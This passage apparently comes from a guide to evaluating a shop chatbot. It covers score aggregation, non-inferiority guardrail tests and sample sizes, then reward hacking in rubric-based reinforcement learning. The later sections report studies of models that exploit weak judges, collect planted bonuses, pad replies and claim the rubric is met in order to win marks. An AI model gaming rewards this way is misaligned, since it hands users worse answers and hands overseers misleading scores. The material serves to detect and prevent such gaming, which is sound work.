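The product and the harmonic mean penalize lost relevance more heavily, but a higher tone score can still offset the loss. Suppose a hypothetical Reply D is as gushing as C and includes the instructions but omits the 30-day deadline, giving it a relevance of 0.66. Its product would be 0.65, slightly above B's. Its harmonic mean would be 0.79, slightly below B's, but would exceed B's if its relevance were 0.68.

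The gate rejects D no matter how warm it is. But it also passes a reply that scores 0.71 for relevance and fails one that scores 0.69, although no customer would notice the difference, and it gives no credit for relevance above the threshold. Gates therefore work best with guards that are naturally pass-or-fail, such as whether the reply answers the question.

In *Balancing the Style-Content Trade-Off in Sentiment Transfer Using Polarity-Aware Denoising*, Mukherjee, Kasner and Dušek (2023) compared systems using an average of this kind. It combined three scores out of 100, one for tone accuracy and two for how much content a rewrite kept. Two older systems scored almost the same, at 53.0 and 52.8. The first had the desired tone in 93.5% of its outputs, but people rated how well it kept the content at 1.19 out of 5. The second had the desired tone in 69.9% of its outputs and was rated 2.30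 for content. Given the sentence "nothing truly interesting happens in this book", the first system wrote "very good for the best" and the second returned the sentence unchanged.

The harmonic mean of the same three scores separates the two systems clearly, at 31 for the first and 43 for the second. The average is also too high for a system that hardly does the task. Translating each sentence into German and back changed the tone in only 0.4% of cases but still averaged 40.9, compared with 58.6 for the best system in the study.

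Mukherjee and colleagues also listed every score separately and had people check the results. The two versions they chose by the average kept content better than any of the four rival systems that people rated. Choosing by the average did no harm there, but they could confirm that only with the separate scores and human ratings.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used the harmonic mean instead. It compared ways of making a language model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its replies. A model judge gave each reply separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. A fluent reply that is all about the bridge but ignores the instruction gets 2, 0 and 2, which gives an average of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0.

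This matters because several of the methods alter the model's internal activity with adjustable strength, and in all of those tested, more strength lowered the relevance score. Wu and colleagues picked the strength with the best harmonic mean on half of the instructions, then reported results on the other half so that a lucky choice would not inflate them. Asking for the concept in the prompt did best, at 0.89 out of 2. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the very low score of one internal method, which did much better with their way of choosing what to alter. Their objection concerns how Wu and colleagues applied the method and doesn't affect the case for the harmonic mean.

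### Joining the scores text by text

A developer can also go wrong by averaging each score over all replies before combining them. Suppose 90 of 100 replies pass on tone and 80 pass on relevance. If the ten that fail on tone are among the twenty that fail on relevance, 80 replies pass both. If no reply fails twice, only 70 do. In general,

tone rate + relevance rate − 100% ≤ share that pass both ≤ the lower of the two rates

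If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, 72% of replies would pass both checks. But a chatbot that drops the answer to make room for thanks fails on relevance in the same replies that do well on tone, which pushes the share towards 70%. The range widens with more checks. If five checks each pass 95% of replies, anywhere from 75% to 95% of replies could pass all five.

Krishna and colleagues built a useless system to show how badly separate averages for meaning and style can mislead. Given informal sentences to make formal, it copied 40% of them unchanged and replaced the rest with random formal sentences. The copies kept the meaning and the random sentences had the right style, so both averages looked respectable, even though hardly any output had both qualities.

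They combined accuracy, similarity and fluency in two ways. The first, taking the geometric mean of the three overall averages, gave the useless system 58.9, ahead of two real ones at 58.7 and 58.5. The second, multiplying the three scores for each sentence and then averaging the products, gave the useless system 7.3 and the real ones 20.0 and 18.6. Only three of the 23 earlier papers they surveyed had combined scores sentence by sentence to measure a system's performance.

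The shop's developer should therefore store all the scores for a reply in one row and report the share of rows that pass every check. She still needs the pass rate for each check, because she can't tell from the joint share which check failed.

### Why "no significant drop" is not enough

Scores vary by chance, so a rule for whole chatbots has to allow for sampling error. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain how Spotify does this. It releases a change only if at least one "success metric" has improved and every "guardrail metric" has passed a non-inferiority test. A metric passes if the data rule out a fall larger than a margin fixed in advance.

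For a single target and any number of guards, the two conditions are

target: change − 1.645 × standard error > 0

guard: change − 1.645 × standard error > −margin

The change is the new version's result minus the old one's, and higher results are better. The standard error measures how far the change could be off by chance. With the one-sided factor of 1.645, a version that has really lost the full margin has only a 5% chance of passing that guard.

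Many teams instead accept a change if the guard shows "no statistically significant drop". Suppose the developer tests 100 replies from each chatbot, and the share that answer the question falls from 90% to 84%. With so few replies, the drop isn't statistically significant, but the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 2. This rule also rewards careless testing, since the fewer replies she scores, the less likely she is to find a significant drop.

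The table applies a 2-point margin to this result and four others, all starting from a relevance rate of 90%. The lower end of each 90% interval has to stay above −2 points.

| Replies per version | Measured change | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6.0 points | −13.8 to +1.8 | Undecided |
| 2,800 | −0.5 points | −1.8 to +0.8 | Guard holds |
| 2,800 | −1.5 points | −2.9 to −0.1 | Undecided |
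| 2,800 | −4.0 points | −5.4 to −2.6 | Too large a fall |
| 20,000 | −0.8 points | −1.3 to −0.3 | Guard holds |

An undecided result isn't evidence that relevance fell by more than the margin, but it doesn't meet the condition either, so the developer has to hold back the new chatbot. In the last row, relevance has almost certainly fallen, but by less than the developer said she would tolerate.

Spotify's full rule would reject that last version, because it also blocks any change that causes a significant drop in a success or guardrail metric. Schultzberg and colleagues see this as protection against unnecessarily wide margins. For some metrics, Spotify sets no margin and checks only for a significant drop. They concede that, strictly speaking, finding no drop is not evidence that a metric has held up, but they accept this because setting a margin for every metric would complicate experiments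 for staff without statistical training.

*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) also makes this distinction. It fixed a margin of 2 points before one experiment. Another experiment had no margin, so the paper describes intervals that include zero as showing no detectable effect, which is a weaker claim than saying two methods perform equally well.

### How many texts the test needs

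If the new chatbot is really as relevant as the old one, the developer wants a good chance of showing it. That chance is the test's power, and 80% is a common choice. The number of replies she needs from each version is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / margin²

where *p* is the relevance rate, *z*₁ is 1.645 for a 5% one-sided error, and *z*₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. With *p* at 90% and a margin of 2 points, this gives

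*n* = 2.487² × 0.18 / 0.0004 ≈ 2,800

The margin matters most, because halving it quadruples the number.

| Margin | Replies per version, 80% power | Replies per version, 96% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11,100 | 20,800 |
| 2 points | 2,800 | 5,200 |
| 3 points | 1,200 | 2,300 |
| 5 points | 450 | 830 |

The formula treats the two sets of replies as unrelated. If both chatbots answer the same messages, they will often fail on the same difficult ones, which makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the chatbots are equally relevant overall but get different verdicts on 10% of messages. The developer can then replace 0.18 with 0.10 and needs only about 1,550 messages.

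She can't save effort by generating 14 replies to each of 200 messages. Replies to the same message tend to pass or fail together, so those 2,800 replies would contain less information than one reply to each of 2,800 different messages.

Mistakes by the judge further increase the number of replies needed. With the model judge's error rates from the section on relevance, a true fall of 2 points would look like a fall of 1.3. Detecting it would take about 7,400 replies per version if the two sets were unrelated. Improving the judge may therefore take less work than collecting more text.

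### What happens with five guards

Each guard can reject a good chatbot by bad luck. If five independent guards each have 80% power, a version that is as good as the old one on all five passes them all with a probability of

0.8⁵ = 33%

With ten guards, only 11% of good versions would pass them all. Schultzberg and colleagues confirmed the figure for five in a simulation. Spotify's full rule, which also checks for significant drops and faulty experiments, accepted a real improvement only about 26% of the time. When the guards were almost perfectly correlated, 77% of good versions passed all five, so the share of good versions rejected depends on how much the guards' measurements overlap.

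To fix this, the developer should give each guard more power. If she wants a total risk of at most 20%, she can divide it by five and allow each guard 4%, which means 96% power. At a margin of 2 points and a rate of 90%, each guard then needs about 5,200 replies per version instead of 2,800. Five independent guards would all pass 82% of the time. If the gain in tone is so small that its test could miss it, she should divide by six, which raises the number of replies to about 5,400.

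With a correction like this, the simulated rule accepted 86% of real improvements. But these figures don't apply if the new chatbot is slightly worse than the old one. A version that has lost one point of relevance is closer to the 2-point margin and will fail more often.

The developer doesn't need a stricter error limit for each guard when using five, because a chatbot must pass all of them. If relevance has fallen by the full 2 points, the chatbot has a 5% chance of passing the relevance guard, so its chance of passing all five can't exceed 5%.

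An evaluator needs to correct for multiple tests if she has several targets and will accept a gain on any of them. Suppose she measures warmth, politeness, playfulness, enthusiasm and empathy, and tests each at the 5% level. If none has really changed and the tests are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one will show an improvement, so she should divide the 5% by five and test each at 1%.

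### Do guards block real improvements?

Even with enough data, every guard adds work and delay, and teams may come to see the guards as obstacles. In *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, Rydberg (2026) disagrees, arguing that it is always easy to make a mature product worse and that AI tools now let teams build more bad ideas as well as good ones.

His figure doesn't show how often guards are right, though. He attributes the 42% to guardrails in one place, but elsewhere says it includes changes that failed to improve their target. He also doesn't say how many of the abandoned changes were good. The article is on the website of Confidence, the testing platform that Spotify sells.

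InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes a milder system at the home-rental company Airbnb, where the affected teams review an experiment that fails a guard. The guards flag about 25 experiments a month, and Airbnb stops about five of them. The other 20 may be false alarms or acceptable trade-offs, but an automatic veto would block them all. We don't know how many of the five were good changes, or how many bad ones the guards missed.

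Rydberg agrees that a failed guard should start an investigation, not settle the matter. But people who like the new version may find a reason to excuse any result, much as OpenAI set aside its testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

The developer can limit this by deciding beforehand what each failure will mean. A fall in accuracy might block the release, while a rise in repetition might lead to a review by someone who didn't work on the new version. She should also drop guards that would never change her decision. But leaving out a guard because it needs too many replies doesn't help if managers will look at its result anyway. As Schultzberg and colleagues point out, the result will still influence the decision, but nobody will have controlled the risk of error.

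### A procedure for the shop

The developer first writes down the target, the guards and their margins, the number of messages, and what she will do about each kind of failure. There is no formula for the margins. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which proposes similar release gates for companies that build on other firms' models, lists reliable thresholds as an open problem. A margin is easier to judge when converted into a number of customers. If the shop gets 10,000 messages a month, a 2-point fall in relevance leaves 200 more people without an answer, and the owner can say whether a warmer tone is worth that.

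A margin of zero isn't practical, because a chatbot exactly as good as the old one would then pass only 5% of the time. For rare but serious errors, such as telling a customer that a damaged battery is safe, she can rule that a single confirmed case blocks the release.

Losses within the margin can also add up. If each of five successive versions loses 2 points of relevance, the last is 10 points worse than the original, even though each was within the margin when compared with the version before it. This is another reason to keep comparing new versions with the original.

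Next, both chatbots answer the same messages. She mixes the replies, removes anything that identifies the version and has the same judge score them all. She can't reuse an earlier judge's scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that mark essays, compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that severity changed in every pair, with no consistent direction. One provider also restricted access to an older model during the study, so keeping the old replies and scoring them again is safer than relying on continued access to the old judge.

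Human readers should not know which version they are reading either, although they may guess which chatbot is the warm one. Nobody should stop the test early because the results look good, or extend it until an inconclusive guard metric passes. Each extra look at the results gives a bad version another chance to pass, unless the developer planned the looks in advance and uses a method that corrects for them.

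Before accepting the result, she reads some of the replies herself. She takes a random sample, which shows what customers will usually get, and adds the replies with the highest tone scores and those that went from pass to fail. If she reads 100 random replies and doesn't find a particular fault, that fault could still affect up to 3% of all replies.

Reading the replies also shows whether the scorer's rule makes sense. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) reports that instruction-following fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but only 0.04 under lenient scoring, after a switch between two versions of a commercial model. The developer needs to see the replies to judge which figure better reflects what a customer would notice. She should also run the chatbot several times on any message where the verdict changed, since one bad reply may be chance. The same paper cites tests of other models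 in which sampling only one reply per item missed 42% of the items whose results had reliably changed.

Finally, she records the decision along with the messages, the versions of the chatbots and the judge, the margins and the intervals. If the owner releases the new chatbot despite a failed guard, she also records his reason and a date for checking whether customers are getting the answers he expected.

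## What happens when the checks become part of the target

A guard metric works partly because nobody is writing to satisfy it. Once the shop's developer has scorers for tone, relevance and fluency, though, she may wonder why she should only test with them when she could train on all of them. The simplest way is to reward a weighted sum:

reward = 0.4 × tone + 0.4 × relevance + 0.2 × fluency

If the three replies are equally fluent, this ranks them as the plain average did, with B (instructions, apology and thanks) first, C (only thanks) second and A (plain instructions) last. But training searches beyond these three replies for any text that earns a high total, including text that the relevance scorer wrongly passes. Hosking and Riedel's question-writing model went wrong this way when they rewarded fluency and relevance together.

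### How a rubric becomes a reward

For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, many researchers now use a rubric with separate criteria for each question. A model judge decides whether each criterion holds, and a formula turns its verdicts into a reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use

*R* = ( Σ₊ *w* *g* + Σ₋ |*w*| (1 − *g*) ) / Σ |*w*|

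Here *w* is a criterion's weight, and *g* is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The first sum covers criteria with positive weights, which describe things a reply should do. The second covers criteria with negative weights, which describe faults, and a reply earns these points by avoiding them. The result lies between 0 and 1.

A rubric for the broken order might look like this:

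| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to return the order | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| States the 30-day deadline | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apologises for the damage | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Thanks the customer | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Makes a false claim about the shop's policy | −4 | No | No | No |
| Reward | | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The ranking is now right. C still gets a third of the points, mostly because it says nothing about the policy and so can't misstate it.

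### One training judge against three others

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested what happens when a model trains on such a reward. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 scientific ones. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three larger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same replies against the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training.

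Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

Under the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, every panel member would have rejected most of the credit the model was newly earning. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. A disputed credit counts only if the whole panel rejects it, so these are probably low estimates.

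Training on the weak judge's reward helped at first. In medicine, the panel's score for the model rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 350, then fell to 0.36 by step 450 while the weak judge's score kept rising. Scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, rose and fell similarly. Exploitation grew in the same way in models two and four times as large.

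Most of the wrong credits came from three kinds of mistake, each accounting for roughly a third. The judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, treated something the reply implied as if it were stated, or accepted the right topic in place of the right claim. For example, if a criterion asked the shop's chatbot to explain how to return an order and who pays the postage, the judge might pass a reply that explained only how to return the order. The strong judge made the same mistakes in almost the same proportions, but only about a seventh as often.

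An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted such a large difference. On replies that medical and scientific experts had also graded, the weak judge's agreement with the experts was 75 to 76 out of 100, and the strong judge's was 80, about the same as the panel members'. Those replies came from GPT-4 models that had never trained against either judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no panel. The model writes replies with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much the probability of those replies drops when the rubric is removed. The drop shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact timing may be partly chance.

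### Why a good judge was not enough

With the strong judge, the trained medical model did better on the rubric. The panel of three models preferred its replies on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the original model's replies on 78.4% without them. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
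|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics is the likely reason. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for avoiding something or verifying that the content was true carried only 8.6%. After training, replies met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, but only 49.6% of the others, down from 51.6%. Replies also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims.

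Such a rubric is easy to write by accident. A medical expert can list the symptoms a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer could mislead or go off topic. The shop's rubric has the same weakness. It gives points for an apology and thanks but sets no limit on them, so a chatbot could thank the customer five times without losing a point.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this explanation is a correlation, since they didn't train a second model on more balanced rubrics. Their instructions to the judges without rubrics also favoured the original model somewhat, because those judges had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate reply.

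*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine with other models. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's replies in 66% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 94%. But both judges almost always preferred the trained model in writing, and they preferred it in most pairs in dialogue, so rubric rewards don't always make text worse. The harm may be greatest where one missing or false statement can spoil an otherwise full answer, as it can with many questions customers ask a shop.

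### Planted biases and claims of success

A real judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by planting one themselves:

training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × *b*

where *b* is 1 if the reply has a chosen feature and 0 if not. The features were certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the reply itself. The researchers trained a small model on two sets of tasks with each feature, making eight runs, and could watch the ordinary score and the bonus separately.

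In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while the ordinary score stalled or fell. One exception was the bonus for blessings in instruction-following tasks, where the model may have produced blessings too rarely to learn that they earned the bonus. It did learn this in medical tasks. Ordinary training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the blessing bonus raised it only to 43.2. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

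The gaming began between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start earlier when good replies already contained the feature more often than bad ones did, because ordinary training was then reinforcing it too. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it is a concern for anyone who rewards warmth. Friendly phrases often accompany good customer service, so a bias towards them may be one of the first that a model learns to exploit.

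Self-praise also emerged without a planted bonus in *OPD Before RL*, published in October 2026. Wang, Shi and colleagues first trained a small model to imitate replies from a larger one that could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score. They then trained the small model by reinforcement learning on science questions. After 600 steps, 75.2% of its replies mentioned the rubric or contained claims about their own correctness, length or structure. One reply, which was supposed to derive a formula from physics, contained the claim that a full derivation was provided, ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria," and received full marks from the judge.

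When the researchers told the same judge not to give credit for claims of success, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A second model, which had learned from the larger model's word probabilities instead of its finished replies, made such claims in only 1.7% of its replies, and its score hardly changed. The finished replies that the first model imitated may have contained a few of these claims, which the reward then made common. Not every run collapsed like this. In the study's main comparison, a different judge had to quote evidence for each criterion about content, and a model trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning still scored 0.815.

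Quoting evidence is like the relevance check in which the shop's judge copies out the words that answer the customer. Wang and colleagues added a useful step by checking that the quotations appeared in the reply.

### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step of training. If "well organised" is a criterion for thousands of questions, a model that opens every reply with a bulleted summary scores higher on all of them. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore removed a random 30 to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. They still scored all replies to the same question on the same criteria, so that the rewards were comparable.

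The models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded their replies to other questions. Removing half of the criteria raised the largest model's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. One of the smaller models gained nothing in medicine from the same change.

The method slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score peaked at 67.5 and then fell 21.5 points with the full rubric, and peaked at 69.8 and then fell 16.4 points with half of it. A developer who can afford the stronger judge would therefore gain more by stopping near the peak. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much to run as GPT-4o-mini, so Yang and colleagues used it only for periodic checks.

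Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward thanks and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a whole improved the stronger judge's scores further.

### Charging for every sentence

Dropping criteria leaves the imbalance between including and avoiding untouched. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, address it directly by adding a second quantity to the reward:

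coverage = weight of criteria met / weight of all criteria

precision = sentences that are both necessary and correct / all sentences

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × coverage / (β² × precision + coverage)

When β is 1, the reward is the harmonic mean of the two, and a higher β gives more weight to coverage. Suppose a reply meets every criterion but only four of its ten sentences are necessary and correct. Its reward is 2 × 0.4 × 1 / 1.4, or 0.57. Deleting the other six sentences raises it to 1.

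A judge decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to criteria. Each criterion is worth one point, split among the sentences that address it. If three sentences thank the customer, each gets a third of a point. The judge sets a cut-off, and sentences that score below it count as unnecessary.

The table compares this reward with several alternatives on medical questions. GPT-5.4 made the comparisons with the original model.

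| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length in characters | Wins against original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Rubric with more weight on avoiding faults | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
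| Coverage and precision, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The study's abstract compares the 68.0% with 10.6%, but in the results the 10.6% is for a method that adds criteria during training. The ordinary rubric's win rate was only 3.1%, so the improvement over it is even larger. In science, the win rate rose from 38.6% to 61.5% with a slightly higher β.

The two obvious repairs to the rubric had almost no effect. One added general criteria requiring every part of a reply to be necessary and every claim to be correct. Two extra verdicts on a whole reply may be too coarse, since deleting one useless sentence from a long reply rarely changes either of them, whereas precision changes with every sentence.

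Using the judge's overall preference as the reward worked surprisingly well. The judge decided only whether a new reply was better than the original model's, taking the rubric, necessity and correctness into account. The resulting replies won nearly as often as those produced with the precision reward. They covered less of the rubric, but a developer with a small budget might accept that for a much simpler method.

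GPT-5.4 had the same instructions as the judges without rubrics in the Scale AI study. Those instructions reward accuracy and brevity, so they favour a model trained for precision. But the precision model won even more often under another set of instructions, 84.8% of the time.

### Making criteria stand or fall together

In a weighted sum, easy extras can make up for a serious omission. Under the shop's rubric, a reply that states the deadline, apologises, thanks the customer and makes no false claim earns 10 of 15 points, or 0.67, even if it doesn't explain how to return an item.

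*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups. A group earns its combined weight only if the reply meets all of its criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the group's points, such as burying urgent advice in a long reply. Suppose the shop puts the instructions, the deadline and the ban on false claims in one group worth 12 points, and the apology and thanks in another worth 3. The reply without instructions now earns 3 of 15 points, or 0.20.

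The study measured coverage of HealthBench's detailed criteria and "appropriateness", the score on separate physicians' criteria that were never used in training. When the smaller of two models was trained with an ordinary rubric reward, its coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. When the training reward used grouped criteria and failure clauses, the reply was half as long and met both.

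Across all cases, the repair raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Both were clearly better than under the ordinary reward, but appropriateness remained far below the untrained model's 54.1. Because the reward adds up the groups, a high score in one can still partly offset a low score in another.

Cutting replies by 42% did not change their appropriateness, while grouping the criteria without changing a word recovered about a third of the loss, so length was not the main problem.

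They could also see the bad incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's replies to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it added 7.3 points under the ordinary rubric, while deleting the most important advice subtracted only 0.9. The shop's developer can run the same test in an afternoon. If deleting the return instructions lowers the score less than an extra apology raises it, she should fix the rubric before she trains on it.

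### Attacking the rubric first

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for loopholes in the rubric before training begins. One language model writes a reply that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. For example, a rubric that checks only whether a reply names the capital of France would give full marks to a reply that names Paris but places it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the faulty reply now loses points and a reviewer finds the remaining criteria intact. This process repeats for up to seven rounds.

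The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of replies where the better one was already known. Rubrics written in one attempt picked the better reply 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for the revised rubrics. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain did not come from longer lists. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing a reply.

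Models trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that adjusted for length or style. But Yang and colleagues did not track exploitation during training, and they describe their evidence that the method reduces exploitation as indirect. An attacker can also miss loopholes that reinforcement learning finds by trying thousands of replies.

### Checks that training never sees

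All of these repairs still require a held-out check, a measure not used in training or selection. Every comparison above depended on one, because the training judge's score kept improving as the replies got worse.

The held-out judge should come from a different model family. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores from a judge in the same family as the training judge also showed a loss of appropriateness, but a smaller one than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores did. The share of the physicians' criteria on which the related judge passed replies that DeepSeek failed rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half afterwards. Training apparently moved the replies towards mistakes that the two related judges shared.

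Judges from different model families can still make the same mistakes. Suppose the shop uses three judges that each pass 30% of replies that don't answer the question. If their errors are independent, all three will pass only 2.7% of those replies. If they err on the same replies, all three will pass 30%, and their agreement will look reassuring. Some shared bias seems likely in Wang and colleagues' experiment with planted features. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a model judge compares general replies, one model trained with a bonus for praising itself scored 10.5, while a model trained on the same tasks without the bonus scored 8.5, even though the self-praising model was much worse at following instructions.

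Two judges can also give opposite results. For science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's reply in 1% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 90%. A developer using either judge alone would have been confident in its result. When two judges differ this much, people who know the subject have to read the replies.

The level of a held-out score also depends on how the check is set up. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had language models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents Covid-19. Because no trial existed, the rubric gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", so an answer with that invented figure scored 100 and an honest one scored 36. Another model checked each answer for such failures against a list of permitted and forbidden claims.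 Three versions of this step gave failure rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7% for the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores. The shop's developer can therefore use the same check to compare two chatbots, but she shouldn't read much into a single failure rate.

A held-out check also becomes less reliable the more it is used, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose she tests twenty versions of the chatbot that all answer 90% of questions, each on a separate sample of 2,800 replies, and keeps the one with the best result. By chance alone, the winner will look about one point better than it is, which is half the 2-point margin she allows for a fall in relevance. Testing the winner on new messages corrects this.

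Testing on new messages doesn't correct the judge's consistent biases. If it tends to pass friendly replies that don't answer the question, versions that write more of them will have a small advantage in every round. Over many rounds, the developer optimises for the judge's mistakes, though more slowly than reinforcement learning would. The same happens if she uses a held-out judge to decide when to stop training, because that judge's mistakes then influence where she stops.

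She can slow this down by using one judge for everyday comparisons and saving another, from a different model family, for the few versions she might release. People who know the shop's policies should also label a fresh sample of replies from those versions. She should record each time she uses the second judge. If a version fails and she adjusts it until it passes, that judge has become part of the selection, so she needs new messages and a different judge for the next release.
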